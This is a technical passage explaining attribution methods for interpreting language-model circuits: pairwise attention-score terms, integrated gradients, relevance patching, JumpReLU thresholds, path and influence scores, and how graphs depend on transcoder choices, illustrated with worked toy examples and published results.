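Kamath and colleagues assign the missing credit without dividing it between the two sides. A head's score for a pair of tokens, before the softmax, is a product of two vectors and a fixed matrix. Sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream describe each vector as a sum of features, a bias b and an error e:

score = (Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ + b + e)ᵀ · W_QK · (Σⱼ aⱼ′vⱼ′ + b′ + e′)

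The left bracket describes the query token, which receives information, and the right bracket describes the key token, which may supply it. Each a is a feature's activation and each v is its direction. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every pair of items, one from each bracket. The term for query feature i and key feature j is aᵢaⱼ′ · vᵢᵀW_QKvⱼ′. All the terms, including those with biases and errors, add up exactly to the score.

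This is completeness for pairs. A product is a joint effect, like the 4 on the heating bill, so a method with one number per feature must either split it or count it twice. Giving each pair its own number avoids this problem but makes the list long. If each side has 100 active features, one head's score for one pair of tokens has 10,000 feature terms.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues first found the heads that carry "Sally" to the last token. The large terms in those heads' scores suggest two heuristics: attending to any name, and attending specifically to the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, they scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where the selected heads compute their scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. They needed fewer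 than half as many when they also froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, which fits their guess that later heads compensate when earlier ones attend elsewhere.

The model's representation of the first "Sally" also has to include the information that it is an aunt's name. The relevant heads attend from "Sally" to earlier tokens and respond to a "first name" feature on the query side paired with a "title before a name" feature on the key side.

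In the multiple-choice prompt, "correct answer" features on the key side cause the heads that matter to attend to them. Part of this effect comes from pairing with the query-side bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. Another part comes from pairing with features for a context that calls for a multiple-choice answer. A bias can be an important part of the explanation, but circuit-tracer's graphs leave biases out.

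Scoring features in pairs can also distinguish mechanisms that a single total for each feature would merge. If the prompt names "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", the model continues with "Sue". "Mary" on the query side pairs with "token after Mary" on the key side, and the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the two sides pair with each other. The cross terms are weak, so these two pairings are distinct mechanisms.

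An attention weight depends on the scores at all positions. In the toy head, the pair (u, x₁) accounts for all of the first token's score of 1.1, and the weight on that token is 0.75. If the second token's score also rose to 1.1, the weight on the first would drop to 0.5, although its own score and list of pairs stayed the same. Kamath and colleagues' method lists the terms, including negative ones, for all positions, but a person still has to work out which competing scores mattered. Some architectures also rotate the query and key vectors according to token position, which adds information that the features do not contain.

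To connect the scores to the graph, Kamath and colleagues compute how much each head contributes to each edge. With transcoders this is difficult, because an edge can run through a chain of heads in successive layers, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the distance. They therefore place sparse autoencoders on the stream at every layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers, so that an edge passes through at most one head at a time. A head's share of the edge from s to t is

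aₛaₜ · (vₜᵀO_hV_hvₛ) · attention_h(pₛ, pₜ)

where O_hV_h is the head's OV matrix and the last factor is its attention weight between the two positions. The price is that edges now pass through the original MLPs, whose nonlinear functions the transcoders had bypassed. Attribution through the MLPs is no longer linear, so the exact sums of the transcoder graph no longer hold in general.

### Integrating over the nonlinear parts

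IG makes the credits of a network's inputs add up to the change in output from the baseline, without freezing any part of the network. Applying IG to features inside the network requires choosing how to vary them, which the original method did not require. An internal feature can change in several ways, either while the input stays fixed or as the input changes.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, let the network's input move from the baseline to its actual value, as IG does, and measure the flow of attribution through a hidden unit y on the way. They call it conductance:

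Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (∂y/∂xᵢ) dt

The chain rule turns this into the integral of ∂F/∂y over the changes in y. If every route from input to output passes through exactly one unit of a set, the conductances of the units in that set add up to F(x) − F(x′). The MLP neurons of a single transformer layer don't meet this condition, because the residual stream carries information past them. Lundstrom and colleagues sum the integrals for only the inputs in a chosen region of an image, to find which neurons are responsible for the credit that region receives.

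In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) build graphs whose nodes are sparse autoencoder features, and use the graphs, for instance, to find and remove features that a classifier should not rely on. In the version that Arora and colleagues call IG-activations, the integral runs over the node's own activation, from its value on a contrasting prompt to its value on the actual one. Everything that does not depend on the node stays as it is on the actual prompt. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the result is the change in output when only that node changes. Two nodes that interact can then both receive credit for the same effect, so the credits need not add up to any particular total. If all the features of one layer change together instead, their credits add up to the effect of changing the whole layer.

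These choices give different results in the following example. Let the input x rise from a baseline of 0 to 3, let the hidden units be p = ReLU(x − 1) and v = x, and let the output be pv. At the baseline, p, v and the output are all 0. At x = 3, p = 2, v = 3 and the output is 6.

| Method | What moves | Credit of p | Credit of v | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | The input x, with p and v following | 4 | 2 | 6 |
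| IG-inputs | The same, but with average gradient times total change | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| IG-activations | One hidden unit at a time | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| IG over the hidden layer | p and v together, in a straight line | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Freezing p | Nothing | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Integrating over one unit at a time gives 2pv again, the same as plain gradient times input. IG-inputs, a method for transformer circuits that Hanna and two colleagues introduced in 2024, comes close to conductance but does not give the correct total, because it multiplies the average gradient by the total change instead of multiplying the gradient by the change at each step. In the example, p does not start to rise until x reaches 1, and the average does not account for this. Arora and colleagues consider conductance the most principled of these extensions and note that recent benchmarks do not use it.

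*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) uses IG to draw the whole network as a graph of interacting features. The features are a new set of directions for each layer, chosen so that few of them interact. The method applies IG between adjacent layers, with the earlier layer's activations as the variables and one feature of the next layer as the function, as in the fourth row. The edges into a feature then add up to its change from the baseline, even though the step between layers is nonlinear. The method produced interpretable graphs for a modular addition network and a small image classifier. On two small language models, including GPT-2 small, the interactions stayed dense and the features were no easier to interpret than principal components.

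Normalization causes trouble for integration too. In the earlier example of w·x/|x|, adding 0.00001 to the squared length makes the function defined at zero. Along the line from zero to (3, 4), nearly all of the rise from 0 to 2 happens in the first hundredth of the way, where the slopes are very steep. The IG credits are about 4.6 and −2.6. They add up to 2, as they must, but freezing gave 1.2 and 0.8. The gap between the two credits grows without limit as the added constant shrinks, so with a zero baseline they depend heavily on a number included only to avoid division by zero. A baseline taken from a real prompt avoids the region near zero.

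### Relevance patching against gradients and integration

All these treatments can produce attributions that add up to some total, so comparing them requires a measure other than the sum. The usual one is activation patching, in which researchers run the model on a prompt, replace one component's activation with its value on a second prompt, and record how the output changes. This takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the changes from one backward pass by multiplying each component's difference between the two prompts by the gradient on the first prompt.

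Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep this procedure and swap the gradient for the coefficient that LRP rules give. Relevance patching, as they call it, needs the same two forward passes and one backward pass. It uses three changes to the backward pass:

- The normalization denominator is constant.
- An activation function such as GELU, which multiplies x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1, keeps that factor constant.
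- Where a model multiplies two computed quantities inside its MLPs, each gets half.

The second change is equivalent to replacing the derivative with the ratio σ(z)/z, as LRP does. For example, GELU outputs −0.16 at x = −1. Its derivative there is −0.08, so gradient times input gives a credit of 0.08, which has the wrong sign. Holding the ratio constant at 0.16 gives a credit of −0.16, which equals the output.

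The test used 100 pairs of prompts for the task of naming the right person, as in the Mary and John example. The two names swap roles in the second prompt of each pair. The table gives the correlations of attribution patching, then relevance patching, with the results of activation patching.

| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.753 / 0.968 | 0.979 / 0.962 |
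| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.740 / 0.853 | 0.461 / 0.965 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.391 / 0.769 | 0.942 / 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.230 / 0.549 | 0.395 / 0.569 |

The increase from 0.006 to 0.956 for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large is the study's most extreme result. Across eight models and three kinds of component, relevance patching did better in 23 of 24 comparisons, but often by much less. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model, relevance patching's correlations were no higher than 0.62.

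These results support only part of the freezing in attribution graphs. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list a rule for freezing attention, but they did not apply it to any model, so gradients still flowed through the attention patterns. The gains come from how they treated normalization and the MLPs.

They also compared relevance patching with IG on features of sparse autoencoders in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The task was subject-verb agreement, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". They selected the features with the highest credits on 300 examples, set everything else to its average value, and measured how much of the model's performance remained on 100 new examples. Circuits from the two methods preserved about the same amount, but IG needed ten integration steps, whereas relevance patching needed one backward pass. Around 100 features accounted for most of the performance,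 while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues argue that the apparent advantage of features over neurons in that last comparison depends on what counts as a neuron. Earlier studies used the coordinates of an MLP's output, after the layer has mixed its neurons together. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations just before the mixing, which made circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller at similar quality.

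Some gap to the autoencoder features remained when they ranked neurons with IG, and changing the attribution method closed it. They developed a form of relevance patching at the same time as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, but theirs does freeze attention patterns, along with the normalization denominators and the nonlinear factor in each MLP. Each MLP then becomes a product of two linear functions of the stream. Every pass through such a product would double the credit, so they apply the halving rule there.

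For each of four types of sentence, they chose neurons using 300 pairs of prompts and tested them on 40 more. They judged each circuit with two tests on the original model, with nothing frozen. Replacing activations outside the circuit with their averages should leave performance intact, and doing the same inside the circuit should destroy it. About 200 neurons chosen by relevance patching came close to the ideal result on both tests. IG with ten backward passes did worse in almost every setting.

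They also tested edges by keeping only the strongest connections among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons. Edges that stopped at intermediate MLPs, and so measured direct effects as in an attribution graph, performed better than IG-inputs and better than edges that included indirect effects. Keeping about 100,000 direct edges preserved more than 80% of the model's performance.

A graph of neurons needs no transcoder, so it has no reconstruction error and no error nodes to absorb part of the sum. Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas question in the instruction-tuned version of Llama and found 257 neurons with substantial credit. From these they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups like those in the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Scaling a group up or down changed the model's answer for every group except "state". But a graph of 257 neurons is still hard to read,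 and picking neurons by hand could favor those that fit the expected story.

The advantage of relevance patching shrinks on an established benchmark for larger components (whole attention heads and MLPs). The score measures how far circuits of all sizes deviate from the full model, so lower is better. Over five tasks on Llama 3.1, IG-activations averaged 0.16 and IG-inputs 0.10. Relevance patching and plain attribution patching, which freezes nothing, tied at 0.08 to two decimals. Arora and colleagues nonetheless call relevance patching the best method on this benchmark.

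## From single edges to paths and whole-graph scores

The edges into a feature end at its pre-activation, just before the threshold is applied. The threshold is the only nonlinear step left in the local replacement model. Any path that continues through the feature to a logit has to pass through it, and any score for the whole graph involves such paths.

### What the threshold does

The function with the threshold, JumpReLU, came into use for sparse features through Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, who define it as

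JumpReLU(h) = h · H(h − θ)

where θ is a positive threshold, learned separately for each feature, and H is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. They wanted to remove false alarms. A feature's pre-activation is often slightly above zero when its concept is absent, and an ordinary ReLU lets these small values through. Lowering the encoder bias would remove them, but it would also lower every genuine activation. A threshold removes the small values and leaves the large ones as they are.

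The drawback is that the output jumps from 0 to θ. If T has a threshold of 3, it outputs 3.5 on the prompt, where h is 3.5. Removing A alone lowers h to 1.5 and switches T off, so the output falls by 3.5, although A's edge is only 2. Removing B alone also lowers the output by 3.5, so the two effects add up to 7, twice T's whole output. In the all-zero state, by contrast, adding A raises h from −1 to 1 and leaves the output at 0.

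The edge weight of 0.5 accurately predicts the effect of small changes in A. If A falls from 4 to 3.5, h falls to 3.25 and T's output falls by 0.25, as predicted. The prediction holds for any increase in h, and for decreases that keep h above the threshold, which is 0.5 below its original value.

A source can also keep a feature inactive. If C were active at 1, h would be 0.5 and T would be inactive. C alone would lower T's output by 3.5 relative to the prompt where C is 0. But the derivative of the output is zero below the threshold, so C gets zero attribution and sensitivity (a) fails. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for known entities suppress "can't answer" features. The graph omits the suppressed features by default.

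### Dividing up T's output

In the all-zero state, h is −1 and T outputs 0. On the prompt T outputs 3.5, so a complete method must give out 3.5 in total. The edges are 2 for A, 2 for B and 0.5 for the error node. The first three methods multiply all of them by the same factor:

- Activation times gradient uses the derivative of the output with respect to h on the prompt, which is 1.
- Integrated gradients (IG) averages that derivative along the straight line from zero, where h rises from −1 to 3.5. It passes 3 after eight ninths of the way. The derivative is 0 before that point and 1 after it, so the factor is 1/9.
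- DeepLIFT divides the change in the output by the change in h, which gives 3.5/4.5, or 7/9.

| Method | A | B | Error node | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| IG, computed in the usual way | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.56 | 1.56 | 0.39 | 3.5 |
| IG with the jump added | 1.56 | 1.56 | 0.39 | 3.5 |
| Shapley value | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 3.5 |

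C is 0 in both states and gets nothing from any of them.

IG falls short by 3, the height of the jump. The derivative does not exist at the jump and is 0 or 1 everywhere else, so the integral leaves out the rise from 0 to 3. The completeness result of Sundararajan and colleagues does not cover T's output, because it requires a continuous function, as they state in a footnote. They advise using more points when the credits do not add up, but here more points only bring the sum closer to 0.5.

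The same missing derivative is a problem in training. A small change in θ has no effect unless θ crosses a pre-activation, so the gradient with respect to θ is zero and can't be used to learn the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead use an artificial derivative of −θ/ε inside a window of width ε around the threshold. They found that ε = 0.001 works well for normalized activations.

Replacing the jump with a steep ramp could similarly repair IG, but sampling such a ramp is unreliable. A ramp 0.001 wide takes up about 1/4,500 of T's line, so a program that evaluates 300 points would miss it about 14 times in 15 and return 0.5. If one point landed on the ramp, where the slope is about 3,000, the sum would be about 45.

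Adding the jump exactly is better. From zero to the prompt, h rises by 4.5. A supplies 2 of that, so it gets 2/4.5 of the jump, or 1.33. Adding the 0.22 from ordinary IG gives 1.56, the same as under DeepLIFT. The two methods must agree because T's output depends on its sources only through h, and each source supplies a constant fraction of the rise in h along a straight line.

*Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019) develops the idea for models that contain decision trees, replacing a jump with a sequence of ever steeper continuous functions. With several variables, many such sequences are possible, and the method uses functions that stay constant in directions parallel to the boundary, as a ramp in h does. According to *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020), the finished method handles boundaries perpendicular to one of the input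 axes, such as a tree's test of whether one variable exceeds 5, and uses the Shapley formula to divide each jump among the variables. The method as it stands doesn't cover T, whose boundary is slanted because all four sources help to decide whether h exceeds 3.

Applying the Shapley formula to T's output as a whole gives the last row of the table. A and B together bring h to exactly 3, which does not exceed the threshold, so T is active only when the error node is also present. All three are equally necessary, so each gets a third of 3.5. This result depends on treating a feature as inactive at exactly its threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues do not specify the value of the step function at zero, because it makes no difference to their integrals. If a feature counted as active at its threshold, A and B would get 1.67 each and the error node 0.17.

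Activation times gradient gives a sum that is 1 too high because the first unit of input only cancels T's constant of −1. If neither the transcoder nor the model adds constants, an active feature's edges add up to its output, so activation times gradient is complete from a zero baseline, while IG's total is always off by θ. The Qwen-3 transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used have constants and an ordinary ReLU, so IG is complete for them and activation times gradient is not. If T's threshold were 0, for example, IG would give its sources the correct total of 3.5, and activation times gradient would still give 4.5.

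### Scores for paths

To trace credit from T to a logit L, suppose T feeds L with a weight of 2, giving that edge a value of 7. A also feeds L directly with a weight of 0.25, giving that edge a value of 1, so L equals 8. The graph starts with two token embeddings, E₁ and E₂. E₁ supplies all of A's activation of 4, and E₂ supplies B's activation of 1.

By the chain rule, the credit that travels along one path is the value of its first node times the weights of all the steps:

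score = a(v₀) · w(v₀→v₁) · w(v₁→v₂) · … · w(vₖ₋₁→vₖ)

An active feature's output rises one for one with its pre-activation, so a path through it has its score multiplied by 1. An inactive feature multiplies the score by 0, which removes the path. The formula uses the weights w, but a graph displays edges, which already include the source's activation. Multiplying the edges from A to T and from T to L gives 2 × 7 = 14, and dividing by T's activation of 3.5 gives the correct score of 4.

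| Path | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| E₁ → A → T → L | 4 × 0.5 × 2 | 4 |
| E₁ → A → L | 4 × 0.25 | 1 |
| E₂ → B → T → L | 1 × 2 × 2 | 4 |
| Error node → T → L | 0.5 × 1 × 2 | 1 |
| T's constant → L | −1 × 2 | −2 |

The scores add up to 8, the value of L. The same happens in any attribution graph. A logit is the sum of its incoming edges plus any constant. Each edge from a feature is that feature's activation times a weight, and the activation is the sum of the feature's incoming edges plus its constant. Substituting the second sum into the first moves the credit one step back. Since the graph has no loops, repeating the substitution eventually leaves only constants and nodes without inputs (embeddings and error nodes).

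Without the constant, the starting nodes' scores sum to 5 + 4 + 1 = 10, but L rises only from 0 to 8 between the all-zero state and the prompt. So the starting nodes' path scores are complete from a zero baseline only if there are no constants, as with the edges into one feature's output.

Summing over features instead of starting nodes counts some credit more than once. A's total score is 5, B's is 4 and T's is 7. These add up to 16, twice the value of L. All of B's credit and all but 1 of A's reaches L through T, so the sum counts it once at A or B and again at T. Summing over the features of a single layer does not work either, because some credit bypasses that layer. T's layer accounts for 7, and the remaining 1 goes directly from A to L.

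Ge and colleagues use the sum over starting nodes to evaluate smaller circuits. Their procedure, hierarchical attribution, stops the backward pass at every node whose score is below a cutoff, so nodes further back get no credit through a node that the circuit leaves out. On 20 prompts for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, hierarchical attribution recovered more of the logit for a given circuit size than the usual practice of finishing the backward pass before discarding nodes.

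They then add up the scores of a circuit's starting nodes to find how much of the logit the circuit accounts for, without running the model again. One advantage they give is that backup components can't compensate for a removal and mask its effect, as they can when someone deletes parts of a running model.

That sum is reliable only if every feature still in the circuit stays on. Deleting A from the example leaves scores that add up to 4 + 1 − 2 = 3. With an ordinary ReLU, which Ge and colleagues use, this is correct, because T falls to 1.5 and L to 3. But with a threshold of 3, T switches off and L falls to 0. Even with a ReLU, the sum can be wrong. Deleting both A and B leaves scores of 1 − 2 = −1, but T's output cannot go below 0, so neither can L. Ge and colleagues note that indirect effects need not be linear, since a feature can switch off along the way.

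### The influence score

Ameisen and colleagues decide which nodes to keep in a graph by ranking them by influence, which also supplies the weights in the completeness score. Let M be a matrix with a row for each target and a column for each source. Its entries are the edges' absolute values, scaled as before so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. T's row contains 4/9 for A, 4/9 for B and 1/9 for the error node, and L's row contains 7/8 for T and 1/8 for A.

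An entry of M² adds up the strengths of all two-step paths between two nodes, M³ covers the three-step paths, and so on. The influence matrix contains all of them:

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends by itself, because no path can be longer than the longest one in the graph. A node's influence on L is its entry in L's row of B. For graphs with several logits, the published pseudocode multiplies B by the logits' probabilities from the wrong side. Logits have no outgoing edges, so anyone who copied it literally would get a score of zero for every node. The description in the text is correct.

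In the example, E₁ has an influence of 7/8 × 4/9 + 1/8 = 0.51, E₂ has 0.39 and the error node has 0.10. The influences of the starting nodes always add up to 1, as they do here. To prove this, let S(v) be the starting nodes' total share in node v, with S = 1 for each starting node. For any other node, S(v) is the average of S over its inputs, weighted by its row of M. The row sums to 1, so if S is 1 for all the inputs, S(v) is also 1. Working forward from the starting nodes extends this to every node, including the logits. The proof requires every non-starting node to have at least one nonzero input. A feature activated only by a constant would have an empty row, and its share would disappear.

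This is the conservation property of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starting from a relevance of 1 at the logit. Credit is divided according to absolute size, as in the earlier example of x₁ − x₂, where x₂ received positive credit for lowering the output.

If every edge is positive and there are no constants, each node's inputs add up to its activation. The activations along a path then cancel, so a starting node's influence equals its path score divided by L. The example nearly meets these conditions. E₁, E₂ and the error node have path scores of 5, 4 and 1, or shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and their influences differ slightly from these shares only because of T's constant.

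Negative edges distort the scores more. Suppose feature U has inputs of +5 and −4, feature V has a single input of +1, and both features feed the logit with a weight of 1. U's inputs nearly cancel, leaving an activation of 1, but their shares of its total absolute input are 5/9 and 4/9.

| Source | Path score | Influence on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| First input of U | 5 | 0.28 |
| Second input of U | −4 | 0.22 |
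| Input of V | 1 | 0.50 |

The source with the smallest path score ranks first because U and V each contribute 1 to the logit, so each has half of the influence to pass on, and U divides its half between two large inputs. U's second input also appears to support the output, although it reduces it. Ameisen and colleagues mention a variant that sets negative edges to zero before normalizing. U's first input would then get all of U's share, and features that act by suppression, like the second input, would drop out of the ranking.

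Judged as an attribution method with a zero baseline, the influence score fails most of the axioms:

- *Completeness.* The starting nodes' shares sum to 1 whatever the logit is. Multiplying every share by the change in the logit would correct the sum but not the signs.
- *Sensitivity (b).* Let a source s feed two identical features P and Q, and let the logit be r + P − Q, which always equals r. If r, P and Q are all 1, s has an influence of 2/3 on a logit that it cannot change. Its path scores, +1 and −1, correctly add up to 0.
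- *Implementation invariance.* A network that outputs r directly computes the same function and gives s nothing.
- *Linearity.* At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ give shares of 3/4 and 1/4. The sum of the two functions is 2x₁, which gives shares of 1 and 0.
- *Symmetry preservation.* Adding a canceling pair like P − Q that reads only x₁ to the function x₁ + x₂ leaves it symmetric but raises the influence of x₁.

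Sensitivity (a) holds in a model without constants. If only one starting node is nonzero and the logit is also nonzero, every active path begins at that node, so its share is 1. With constants, the axiom can fail because a starting node may switch off a feature that would be active in the all-zero state.

### Pruning and checks by ablation

By default, Ameisen and colleagues prune a graph by keeping the most influential nodes until these account for 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keep the highest-scoring edges until these account for 98% of the total score. On their prompts, this typically left about 10% of the nodes and about 0.2% of the edges.

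The 80% is a share of the total influence over nodes at every depth, not of the logit. This total counts the same credit once for each step, as the sum over features did. In the example, the total is 2.78, the average path length weighted by strength. T accounts for only about 31% of it, although 7 of the logit's 8 units pass through T. Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand. Hanna and Ameisen also use influence before a graph is finished, to choose which features to include, up to a maximum of 7,500.

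Ameisen and colleagues checked the score against the original model by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measuring how much the activations of later features changed. The influence of one feature on another had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. This supports using influence as a ranking but does not test the axioms, because both quantities ignore sign and a rank correlation cannot show whether credits add up.

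Hanna and Ameisen measured how much of an effect runs through multi-step paths. Qwen-3 models had to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", which requires anticipating "accountant". When a model correctly predicted "an", a larger share of the influence passed through features for the planned word than when it failed. The share was still small, probably because much of the influence passes through features that promote both "a" and "an".

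Multiplying the planning features by five made "an" much more likely in cases where the model had failed. When Hanna and Ameisen held all other features fixed, leaving only the direct edges to the logits, the effect was much weaker and went in the wrong direction as often as the right one, so looking only at direct edges would have missed most of what these features do.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, ablated whole groups of features. They built one graph for the next token's logit and another for the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept such as toxicity from the residual stream. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that appeared only in the toxicity graph lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the predicted token. Removing the features that appeared only in the logit graph changed the token every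 time and left the probe's score at 101.8. The effects were less separate for a truthfulness probe, where removing the probe's own features changed the token in a quarter of cases. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, removing those features had almost no effect on the truthfulness probe's score.

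## Whether the graph depends on how the model is implemented

For an attribution graph, the "implementation" in implementation invariance can refer to the language model, the transcoder that supplies the features, or the scale and number of features in one local replacement model.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Effect on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| The language model's internal computation | Its function from input to output | Nodes and edges can all change |
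| The transcoder | The language model and the prompt | Features and their edges change, but each MLP's total contribution to a logit does not |
| The scale of a feature, or the number of copies of it | Everything the local replacement model computes | A rescaled feature keeps its outgoing edges, and the edges of a split feature keep their sum |

### Rescaling and splitting a feature

Feature A in the toy case is active at 4 and has a weight of 0.5 into T. Doubling A's encoder vector and threshold while halving its decoder vector changes nothing else in the model. A is then active at 8 with a weight of 0.25, so its edge into T is still 2.

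Training does not determine this scale, because the sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends on a feature's activation times the length of its decoder vectors, and this product stays the same when one factor doubles and the other halves. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) removes the ambiguity by rescaling every decoder vector to length 1.

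The edges into A do change, because A's pre-activation doubles. The edge from the embedding E₁, for example, rises from 4 to 8. Comparing the sizes of two edges therefore makes sense only if they have the same target. Path scores and influence stay the same. The path from E₁ through A and T to the logit still scores 8 × 0.25 × 2 = 4, and influence uses only each edge's share of its target's input, which the doubling doesn't change.

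The affine scale invariance axiom of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also covers conversions that move the zero point, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, and moving a feature's zero point does change its edges.

Now suppose that two copies replace A, each active at 2 with the same weight of 0.5. Each copy has an edge of 1 into T. The two edges add up to 2, so T's pre-activation is still 3.5, but B, which used to tie with A for the largest edge, now has the largest edge alone. A's influence on the logit was 0.51, compared with 0.39 for B, but each copy's influence is only 0.26. If the graph were limited to two features, it would show T and A before the split but T and B after it.

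Some attribution methods do not even preserve the sum. The Shapley value gave A, B and the error node 1.17 each of T's output of 3.5, because T switches off if any one of them is removed. After the split, T requires four sources, so each gets 0.875, and the two copies of A together get 1.75 instead of 1.17. Similarly, a participant in a project with shared costs could change its bill by registering as two. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn mention work in economics that characterizes the Aumann-Shapley method, the source of integrated gradients (IG), by constraints on merging and splitting participants.

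Exact copies of a feature should be rare in a trained cross-layer transcoder. The penalty Ameisen and colleagues use levels off for strong features, so one feature at full strength is penalized less than two at half strength. Splitting usually produces more specific features instead. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and the features became more specific as the transcoder grew. Several specific features can also be active together. In the acronym prompt, three features are active on the word "Digital", and they respond to the word in different cases and contexts.

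A dictionary (the set of features in a sparse autoencoder or transcoder) with more features does not always mean that the model distinguishes more concepts. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with only two underlying features, where a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features got a better combined score for reconstruction and sparsity than the best dictionary of two.

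### Two networks for one function

The function max(x₁, x₂) can be computed as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) or as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both networks output 3 at the input (3, 1), but their attribution graphs have little in common.

| | x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit | Active at 2 | Inactive, so it has no node |
| Edges into the output | 2 from the hidden unit, 1 from x₂ | 3 from x₁ |
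| Edges into the hidden unit | 3 from x₁, −1 from x₂ | None |
| Total path score of x₁ | 3 | 3 |
| Total path score of x₂ | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |

For each input, the path scores add up to the same total in both networks. That total is the input's gradient-times-input attribution, which does not depend on the hidden units.

The pair F and G that Sundararajan and colleagues used against DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) behaves the same way. At (3, 1), the edges into the outer unit are 3 and −1 in F, with a constant of −1, and 2 and −1 in G, with no constant. Yet in both networks the total path score is 3 for x₁ and −1 for x₂.

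In a language model's graph, even these totals can depend on the implementation, partly because error nodes have no inputs, so any path that would run through them stops there. Freezing the attention patterns can also make the totals depend on the implementation. For example, two simplified attention heads without a softmax can both compute x₁x₂. The first uses x₁ as the attention weight and x₂ as the content, and the second does the reverse. At (2, 3), with the weights frozen, all 6 units of credit go to x₂ in the first head and to x₁ in the second.

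### One model with two transcoders

Two graphs of the same model on the same prompt must agree on some quantities, even if they use different transcoders. The error terms restore each MLP's true output, and the frozen attention patterns come from the original model. Each MLP's total contribution to a logit and the direct edges from embeddings to logits are therefore the same in both graphs. The transcoder determines how each MLP's total is divided among features and errors, and which earlier nodes connect to those features.

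The transcoder's design affects path length. In the earlier capital-city example, paths averaged 2.3 edges with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Shi and colleagues quote the same two figures as values for the 18-layer model in general. Ameisen and colleagues found that much of the difference comes from chains of similar features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph replaces them with features in layer 1.

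The shorter cross-layer graph is easier to read, and a feature missing from the dictionary is less likely to interrupt its paths. But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other through later layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues write that if the interaction also occurs in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder misrepresents that model's mechanism.

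Two dictionaries can also reconstruct the model's activations equally well and still credit different features. Ameisen and colleagues mention features such as "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles", where specific features have taken over part of a general feature's role. The name for this is feature absorption. Shi and colleagues give a small example from Chanin and colleagues, which one can apply to this case:

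- In one dictionary, a "US city" feature and a "New York" feature are both active at 1 on the words "New York", and each writes along its own direction.
- In the other, the "New York" feature writes along both directions, and the "US city" feature is inactive on "New York".

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly. If a later feature reads only the city direction, with a weight of 3, it has an edge of 3 from "US city" in one graph and from "New York" in the other. The second dictionary has the lower sparsity penalty because it uses one active feature instead of two, so training can select it even if the model processes New York like any other city.

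### The effect of the random seed

The features learned in training can depend on the random seed that sets the initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used several seeds to train sparse autoencoders on the same model and data. With 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred across seeds. Autoencoders with an ordinary ReLU were more stable than those with TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features.

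The share of matching features was much higher in a pair of smaller dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 features each, using different seeds. According to Shi and colleagues, 94% of the features in the first had a match in the second with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

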